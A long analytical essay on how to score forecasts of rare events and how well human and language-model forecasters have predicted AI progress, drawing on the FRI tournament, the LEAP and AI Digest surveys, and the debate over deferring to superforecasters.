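Warnings issued at random score zero and the best possible score is 1. Finley's tornado forecasts had a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, which gives an index of 0.75. This is a much fairer result than his percentage correct. (Always saying "no tornado" has no defined index, since that rule never gives a warning.)

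A forecaster could get a perfect result on an earlier score, the extreme dependency score, by predicting the event every time. The score also depended on the base rate. In one of Ferro and Stephenson's examples, the event becomes three times as common while the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The extreme dependency score drops from 0.59 to 0.34, while SEDI stays at 0.71.

Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the forecasts before calculating SEDI, so that the number of warnings matches the number of events. Finley gave 100 warnings for 51 events, so his SEDI of 0.75 is only a rough guide. The index also works only for yes-or-no warnings, so it can't distinguish a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast if neither leads to a warning. And if a record contains only one event, the hit rate is either 0% or 100%, so SEDI takes its worst or best possible value.

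In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite for a forecast of zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare methods of estimating how often a small language model will produce a particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method often scored best when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, a rival method that tended to overestimate could score better. Using the score requires knowing the true probability, which researchers can establish for a small language model but not for a pandemic or a war.

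### Are forecasts below 5% any good?

Evaluators have few good tests of very small probabilities. Even 1,000 independent forecasts of 2% can't distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 1.5%, because a well-calibrated forecaster would expect 20 events but could easily see anywhere from 11 to 29. Prediction markets have far more questions, and the heavy losses on Kalshi's cheapest contracts suggest a large error in the market's lowest probabilities.

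The superforecasters' record provides little evidence of how well they predict rare events, because the organizers of the IARPA tournaments avoided asking about them. Tetlock and colleagues explain that experts chose questions they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of resolving Yes. They say nobody has tested whether superforecasting teams can adapt to extreme risks. They also see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

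Their rough figures for ordinary questions show why rare events are harder. A superforecaster who catches half of the events raises a false alarm on 16% of non-events, compared with 31% for a regular forecaster. If both were equally good at spotting events with a 1% chance, about 3% of the superforecaster's alarms and 1.6% of the regular forecaster's would be correct. The superforecaster would be almost twice as reliable and still nearly always wrong when raising an alarm. (Whether a 3% chance justifies acting depends on the costs.)

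Rounding loses information about small risks. A forecaster who can answer only in steps of 5% has to report a 1% belief as 0% or 5%. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from more precise probabilities were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. His coauthor Barbara Mellers said that scales with too few categories discard information, especially from the most accurate forecasters.

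Noise causes a different problem, because a forecast near zero can be much too high but only slightly too low. If 95 people say 0.1% and five people misread the question and say 50%, the average is 2.6%. The median is still 0.1%, which is why researchers often prefer it for small risks. But if those five people had understood the question and knew something the others didn't, the median would not reflect their knowledge.

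The way researchers ask about small risks can also change the answers. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to consider them. To study this, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers can calculate the right answer. It was also testing comparisons with familiar risks, such as asking whether an event is more or less likely than being struck by lightning.

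Consistency checks and simulated worlds would find different faults. If a forecaster gives a disaster a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, a consistency check can catch the mistake before either date. But a forecaster who gives every disaster a one-in-a-billion chance could pass that check even if the forecasts are far too low. Testing the forecaster in simulated worlds would expose that error, although someone who does well in a simulation may still misjudge the real world.

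Language models have the same difficulties and some of their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had models estimate how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Most of the estimates were well calibrated, with errors of between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. A two-point error hardly matters for a 40% success rate, but it is twenty times the size of a 0.1% risk. Statistical corrections can also go wrong at the extremes. If a developer doubles a model's log odds because its ordinary forecasts are too close to 50%, a forecast of 5% becomes 0.3%. That correction may work well for elections but be badly wrong for disasters, because the data used to choose it included almost none.

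More capable models can even be worse at predicting extremes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed language models the early growth of 50 simulated epidemics and asked for a range of future case numbers. In each simulation, a public-health intervention later brought cases down. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). The stronger models detected the exponential growth and set the top of their ranges too high. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the crisis, but its estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

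The Brier score hid this problem because its penalty on a yes-or-no question is at most 1. If the question is whether cases will pass 10,000, that maximum is the same for a forecaster who expected 20,000 cases and one who expected 20 billion. Merrill and colleagues also tested models on a strategy game, with both yes-or-no questions and questions about amounts. At the longest forecast period, more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (+0.45) and worse on the amounts (−0.42). The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, and naming the disease and country fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for every subject. It is still good evidence that a model's record on yes-or-no questions can be misleading about its forecasts of extremes.

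An evaluator with forecasts for many rare events can also add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests this for forecasts of biological attacks, where apparently one attack had happened in the period. But one event is too few to distinguish between moderately different views. Suppose one group's probabilities add up to 0.5 attacks and another's to 3. If the first group is right, there is a 39% chance of at least one attack, and if the second is right, there is a 20% chance of no more than one.

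### Scoring forecasters against each other

When the outcome won't arrive for decades, researchers can score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong track records into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that team's median is to do the same research.

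The method can also reward forecasters who do no research. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could win by researching the question and all saying 500 million, or by skipping the research and all saying zero. Saying zero no longer works if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research. The organizers also have to stop friends on different teams from coordinating their answers. Someone with private information also has a reason to leave it out if the other team is unlikely to find it.

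Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19, that all resolved within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, which were offered prizes for accuracy, prizes for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or prizes unrelated to accuracy. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

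| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes unrelated to accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

The reciprocal method worked about as well as ordinary scoring on the central estimates. It did slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03), but that result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers measured it. They added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of five percentiles, so a forecaster could get the best score by giving the same number for all five.

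This experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to do careful work on short-term questions, but it can't show that their answers to long-term questions are right. The paper's mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average, which rules out shared mistakes. If a whole panel believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and the truth is 1%, the forecaster who predicts 0.1% will get the best score.

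FRI used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes. On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other participants would say. Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that people who predicted others well tended to give lower risks. Nobody has established that people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate about the distant future, so this result is not yet a reason to trust the lower estimates. Superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known what their colleagues thought.

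### Can near misses fill the gap?

Forecasters can build a record on smaller events that come before a catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of minor naval clashes in the South China Sea, which could be early warnings of a war between the United States and China. Such events are common enough to score, and a forecaster who predicts them well may also notice when the larger danger is growing.

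The argument depends on the link between the warning and the catastrophe. Suppose a type of factory has five near misses a year and one near miss in 500 becomes a disaster, so the annual risk is about 1%. Over ten years, a forecaster could show skill at predicting the 50 near misses. But if none of them became a disaster, the record would rule out (at the 5% level) only a chance of disaster above 5.8% per near miss, or 26% per year. Ten years without a disaster would give the same 26% limit even if nobody had counted the near misses.

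Near misses help when other evidence shows how often they turn into disasters. If the factory's last safety valve failed in 20 of 10,000 tests, engineers can multiply that failure rate by the number of near misses to estimate how many disasters to expect. The estimate is reliable if most disasters would happen this way and the valve works as it did in the tests. It is less reliable if managers change the factory in response to each near miss, or if the most likely disaster is a fire that never involves the valve.

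Researchers use the same principle to estimate rare events in simulations. A one-in-a-million event might require six steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. The method that Parulekar and Liu adapted estimates the probability of each step separately by repeatedly restarting the simulation from the runs that got furthest. Nobody can restart history from the Cuban missile crisis to see how often it ends in nuclear war, so forecasters have to judge the later steps with little or no data.

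Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones can also go badly wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used results from a limited set of prompts to forecast how often language models would begin a reply with an offensive word when answering real users' toxic messages. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that such forecasts can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that real users will provide. Retraining the models to fail more predictably improved the forecasts, but people forecasting wars or pandemics don't have that option.

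Even a good early warning can't settle a disagreement if both sides thought it about equally likely. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters in FRI's tournament often agreed on short-term questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-term risks. If worried forecasters give an event a 60% chance and skeptics give it 58%, seeing it happen favors the worried side by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If the skeptics had given it 6%, the ratio would be 10 to 1. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions about AI, and produced 75 whose answers should change people's estimates of the risk.

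## Do good records on ordinary questions carry over to questions about AI?

So far, good records have carried over badly to questions about how fast AI will improve. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting short-term geopolitics, and they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. It is much less clear whether they are also wrong about the dangers of AI, because hardly any questions about those have resolved.

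Forecasters can be accurate on average and still biased on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the million-question calibration study mentioned earlier found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Anyone relying on a forecaster's views about AI should therefore look for a record on AI questions.

### The 2022 tournament

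The most direct test is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated long-term risks and answered shorter-term questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and FRI then compared the groups' accuracy on them.

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. So the superforecasters' general skill helped on these unfamiliar subjects, but no more than expertise did.

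Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median had a slight and uncertain lead over the no-change rule, but no lead over the trend rule.

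On AI, both groups were too low, and the superforecasters were lower. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
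| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Large errors on a few questions can disappear in an overall average. If the olympiad forecast counted as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score on it would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. Spread over 38 questions, that difference is only 0.003. (FRI used a different accuracy measure, but the same thing happens with any average over mostly unrelated questions.)

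Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology, so the superforecasters didn't underestimate all new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

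These results also weaken the case for trusting the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, and they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology in a period when optimistic forecasts about AI were more accurate.

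Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in two earlier contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their forecasts were far too low, and forecasters made the same mistake in his follow-up contest for 2023. In that contest, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, the reverse of what FRI found.

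AI researchers had done better in an older survey, in which 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions six years later and concluded that, overall, they had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

### Forecasts made since then

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analyzed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X, and they expected far more from AI than the general public does. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

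| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | too low |
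| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were good, but the revenue forecast was the largest miss. Epoch AI found that part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion.

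The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new biological threats. They hadn't expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough for the higher rating.

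*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes FRI's monthly surveys, which collect forecasts about AI from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel, called LEAP, is unrelated to the forecasting system of that name described earlier. The second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Many of the panel's early forecasts have already proved too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several of them with the results. Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and reports his own forecasts for two of the benchmarks, which were more optimistic than most panelists'.

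| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
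| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The METR time horizon, named after the research group that measures it, is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate. METR measures length by the time the task takes a skilled person.

Some panelists were much closer than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard questions by 2030. The best models had already passed 50% by the end of 2025. The institute plans to identify the people who did best on such questions and look at what else they believe.

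LEAP's forecasts about AI's wider effects need careful reading. One question asked panelists to predict other people's judgments, but the first report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected the error.

Forecasts of very fast AI progress have sometimes been too high. The scenario AI 2027, published in 2025, described how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numbers in February 2026 and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July after more results came in. But even AI 2027 underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion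 a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Forecasters can also be right about a benchmark and wrong about what it implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length is 33 times that of the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times that at Google. If this comparison is fair, people who extrapolated from benchmark scores to AI's usefulness in research were far too optimistic, even if their benchmark forecasts were too low. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy look better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

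Metaculus' record on AI looks worse than its general record, but the AI questions may simply have been more uncertain. Its forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI had an average Brier score of 0.207 in one analysis, compared with 0.126 across all subjects in 2023. On questions that asked for a number, the community's worst AI forecasts were overconfident, with too little probability on values far from the central estimate.

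### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2026 people had solved only one. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters at that point gave AI about a 5% chance of solving another that year.

OpenAI announced on September 8 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute subject expertise. By early December, AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the Millennium Prize problems.

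A 5% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0. A 50% forecast would have given the event ten times as much probability. One such miss doesn't prove bad forecasting, but the forecasters made their forecasts only a few months before the result, and had already seen AI win gold at the olympiad and FrontierMath scores climb.

Specialists also expected it to take much longer. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".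 Schmidt deserves credit, but people have made thousands of public predictions about AI, so someone was likely to get this right.

The wording of such questions can determine which forecasters turn out to be right. LEAP asked in 2025 for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. A different question would have been whether the Clay Mathematics Institute would award a prize in 2026 for AI's work. Formal validation can take years, so even someone who expected AI to solve or help solve a problem could reasonably have given that second question a probability of 5% or lower.

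The 5% figure is also some of the little evidence on how well language models forecast AI. Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but nobody appears to have published a separate score for language models' forecasts on the subject. Wilson reported a near-tie between bots and professionals across many kinds of questions. The systems may also have read human forecasts before giving their own. If so, their agreement on 5% adds little evidence. Metaculus and FRI could learn more by labeling the AI questions they have already scored and reporting each group's results on them.

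### Why were the forecasts too low?

Superforecasters may have learned habits on ordinary questions that make their forecasts about AI worse. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for events a few months away but may be a bad one over longer periods. Short-term forecasters get feedback that rewards this habit, and may not know where their intuition comes from. The habit would also lead them to choose ordinary technologies as the reference class for AI.

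This explanation fits the AI results but not the tournament's climate results, where the same people expected too much change. Superforecasters also aren't always slower than experts to expect progress in AI. Good Judgment quotes a LEAP survey from February 2026 on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July, FRI was reporting likely parity, so the superforecasters look closest. They know forecasting well, which would explain why they did better on this question than on those about mathematics or programming. Some also thought that ForecastBench's design made an early AI win more likely.

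Superforecasters and experts now nearly agree on the date of human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050.

Lack of domain knowledge explains some of the misses, but people called "experts" differ widely in what they know. AI experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament but worse in Steinhardt's second contest. The researchers who said 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences, but someone can know how to train a model without having studied how fast scores rise. The AI Digest's respondents were fairly junior. Among the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. The respondents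 still predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, while Todd, forecasting eight months later, expected a lower score for the end of 2026.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes in how he extended the trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't fully understood that early gains on a benchmark are deceptively small. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it rises from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two points each time will soon be far too low. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

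Alexander reports that some experts deny AI forecasting has a special problem. The best argument for their view is that critics are counting the same surprise many times. The methods that make a language model better at competition mathematics also help it with programming and exams, so if developers find a better training method, forecasts on all three can fail together.

On each of the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. How strongly this favors the experts' view of AI progress depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, the ratios can be multiplied, and they favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If all four came from a single surprise, the evidence is only about as strong as one typical result, or 2.8 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and probably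 nearer the low end for the three language benchmarks.

Forecasters were too low in 2021, in 2022 and again in 2025, even though they could have learned from the earlier misses. A single surprise can't easily explain repeated misses in the same direction. There is some double counting, because Steinhardt's contests and FRI's tournament both used MATH and MMLU. The AI Digest's results also show that well-informed people could predict a year's benchmark progress roughly correctly.

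Critics can also choose the worst misses after the fact. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had settled by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. The other four predicted faster progress than occurred, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of that list would conclude that people overestimate AI, the opposite of what Todd's list suggests.

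Neither list is a fair sample. Predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme, and a writer arguing that people underestimated AI is likely to remember benchmarks that AI passed earlier than expected. Todd does, however, report where his own forecasts were right or may prove too high. FRI's tournament and the AI Digest survey are better evidence because the organizers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. But they still chose what to ask, and a set made up largely of benchmarks will favor people who expect scores to rise quickly.

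### The dispute over deference

The record has led some AI specialists to give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight. Thomas Larsen, a coauthor of AI 2027, started a dispute about this in 2026 by listing four reasons to defer to someone. You might defer to people if they have a good record on the exact subject, or if their field selects strongly for correct beliefs, as mathematics does because others can check a proof. You might also defer if they keep making arguments that prove right when examined, or if they are honest and much more intelligent than you.

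Larsen thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, and they are selected by a much weaker process than mathematicians are. The superforecasters he has talked to seemed sensible but didn't know much about AI, and they relied on arguments such as the rarity of extinction from new technology. He thinks AI is more like a new species than like earlier inventions. He also worries that if everyone defers to everyone else, a group will produce fewer new ideas and copy its members' mistakes.

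One critic replied that superforecasters are still a sensible starting point, because AI's effects depend on regulation, the speed of business adoption and technical progress, and nobody has a proven record on all three. An "expert" in such a field may just be someone with strong opinions. The critic accepted that the benchmark misses count against superforecasters and that people should shift towards the views of specialists who have done better. The disagreement is over how far to shift, which the critic wanted somebody to work out mathematically.

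The ratios from the 2022 tournament give a rough answer. Suppose a reader starts out thinking superforecasters are three times as likely as experts to have the better view of AI progress. If the four AI results are independent, the reader should end up favoring the experts by about 22 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, the reader should consider the two groups about equally reliable. Larsen's conclusion therefore depends on the results being nearly independent or on support from the other contests, while the critic's depends on the misses sharing a cause.

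The critic also called Larsen's reasoning partly circular, because Larsen uses his own views about AI to decide that superforecasters reason badly about it. Larsen replied that judging people's arguments is a legitimate way to decide whether to trust them, and he is right that nobody can avoid doing this entirely. But two people who disagree about AI will each find the other's arguments weak, so a record of scored forecasts can settle much more between them than judging arguments can.

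Larsen conceded that benchmarks might not track AI's effects on the world, and said he knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about those effects. He doubted that superforecasters would have predicted revenue well. LEAP offers a small test of this, and the superforecasters' revenue forecast for the end of 2026 was too low. The critic had already called revenue a stronger point against superforecasters than benchmarks were.

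Specialists' records may also be less useful from now on. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people predicted AI well by taking steady technical trends seriously, and that politics, economics and culture will matter more in the coming years. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote before he co-wrote AI 2027. Its technical forecasts held up, including the forecast that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. A reader could reasonably trust such a specialist more than a superforecaster on next year's benchmark scores, but less on whether Congress will pass a law about AI.

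### Forecasts of harm

None of these results directly tests a forecast of catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the danger to humanity by 2100, and they were furthest apart on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives each group's median estimate for all causes combined:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
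|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

FRI had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-term estimates to believe. In its 2025 study, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently give either high or low risk estimates.

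This result is weaker than it sounds because FRI measured accuracy over all 38 questions, so skill at predicting hydrogen prices counted as much as skill at predicting AI. With so few questions, luck would also hide a modest correlation. The AI Digest survey had a similar result on AI alone. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast AI developments in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

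The tournament's experts were an unusual sample of their fields. Readers of the FRI announcement noted that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so differences in how dangerous they think the world is may explain part of the disagreement about AI.

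The form of the question can change estimates of extinction risk. When FRI asked members of the public to answer in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

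In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions that might settle the disagreement. FRI reports that the worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 160, far more than the differences on benchmarks.

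A forecaster who was wrong about the pace of AI may have to raise their estimate of harm, depending on how they arrived at that estimate. Suppose two skeptics each gave fast progress a 10% chance and now accept that it is happening.

| | Chance of catastrophe if progress is slow | If progress is fast | Estimate before | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First skeptic | 0.2% | 4% | 0.58% | 4% |
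| Second skeptic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.21% | 0.3% |

The first skeptic doubted catastrophe because they expected AI progress to be slow, and should now be about seven times as worried. The second believed that people would keep even very capable AI under control, and the benchmark results provide almost no evidence about that. To tell the two kinds of skeptic apart, a researcher would have to ask each person for two forecasts of catastrophe, one assuming fast progress and one assuming slow progress.

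The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

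## How much should strategic advice rest on language-model forecasts?

Language-model forecasts are good enough to use routinely in strategic advice, but a decision shouldn't rest on them alone. The best systems roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Advising a government, a laboratory or a funder also takes other abilities, and the evidence on whether language models have them is limited or unfavorable. A low forecast probability of disaster is an especially weak reason to skip a cheap precaution against it.

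### What a probability leaves out

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to pay for safety audits of chemical plants. A forecast that 11% of plants will have an accident this year doesn't help, because the foundation needs to know how many accidents the audits would prevent. Its adviser has to forecast accidents with and without audits, check that the audits cause the difference, and compare the benefit with the cost.

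A perfectly accurate forecast can still mislead the foundation. Suppose half the plants are dangerous and half are safe, and an audit halves the chance of an accident at both kinds of plant. Inspectors currently audit 80% of the dangerous plants and 20% of the safe ones.

| Chance of an accident | With an audit | Without an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | 15% | 30% |
| Safe plants | 2.5% | 5% |
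| All plants, as inspectors choose them now | 12.5% | 10% |
| All plants, if every plant were treated alike | 8.75% | 17.5% |

Audited plants have more accidents than unaudited ones (12.5% against 10%) because inspectors mostly visit dangerous plants. A conditional forecast, the chance of an accident given an audit, should therefore be 12.5%. But the foundation needs a causal forecast, which compares accident risk at the same plants with and without audits.

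Alexander describes the same problem in politics. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue for another year, so the economy would look worse after an opposition win even if the new government's policies did no harm. He suggests getting closer to causal forecasts by adding background conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast. At $8 per forecast, the price of the respiratory-infection forecast described earlier, a language-model forecaster could cover them all for about $8,200.

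At least one company already does something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the adviser leaves out a condition that matters, such as how dangerous each plant was to begin with, or holds constant something that the decision changes. For example, if audits work by getting managers to replace faulty valves, comparing only plants with equally good valves would hide the benefit.

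Some companies now sell the two kinds of forecast separately. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one tool for events outside their control and another for their own choices, such as how much to fund a project.

### When a good score goes with bad advice

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%, which is the cost divided by the loss prevented. If the true chance is 2%, the precaution is worth buying.

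| Adviser's forecast | Does the client buy? | Client's expected cost | Added to adviser's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No | 2 | 0.000225 |
| 2% | Yes | 1 | 0 |
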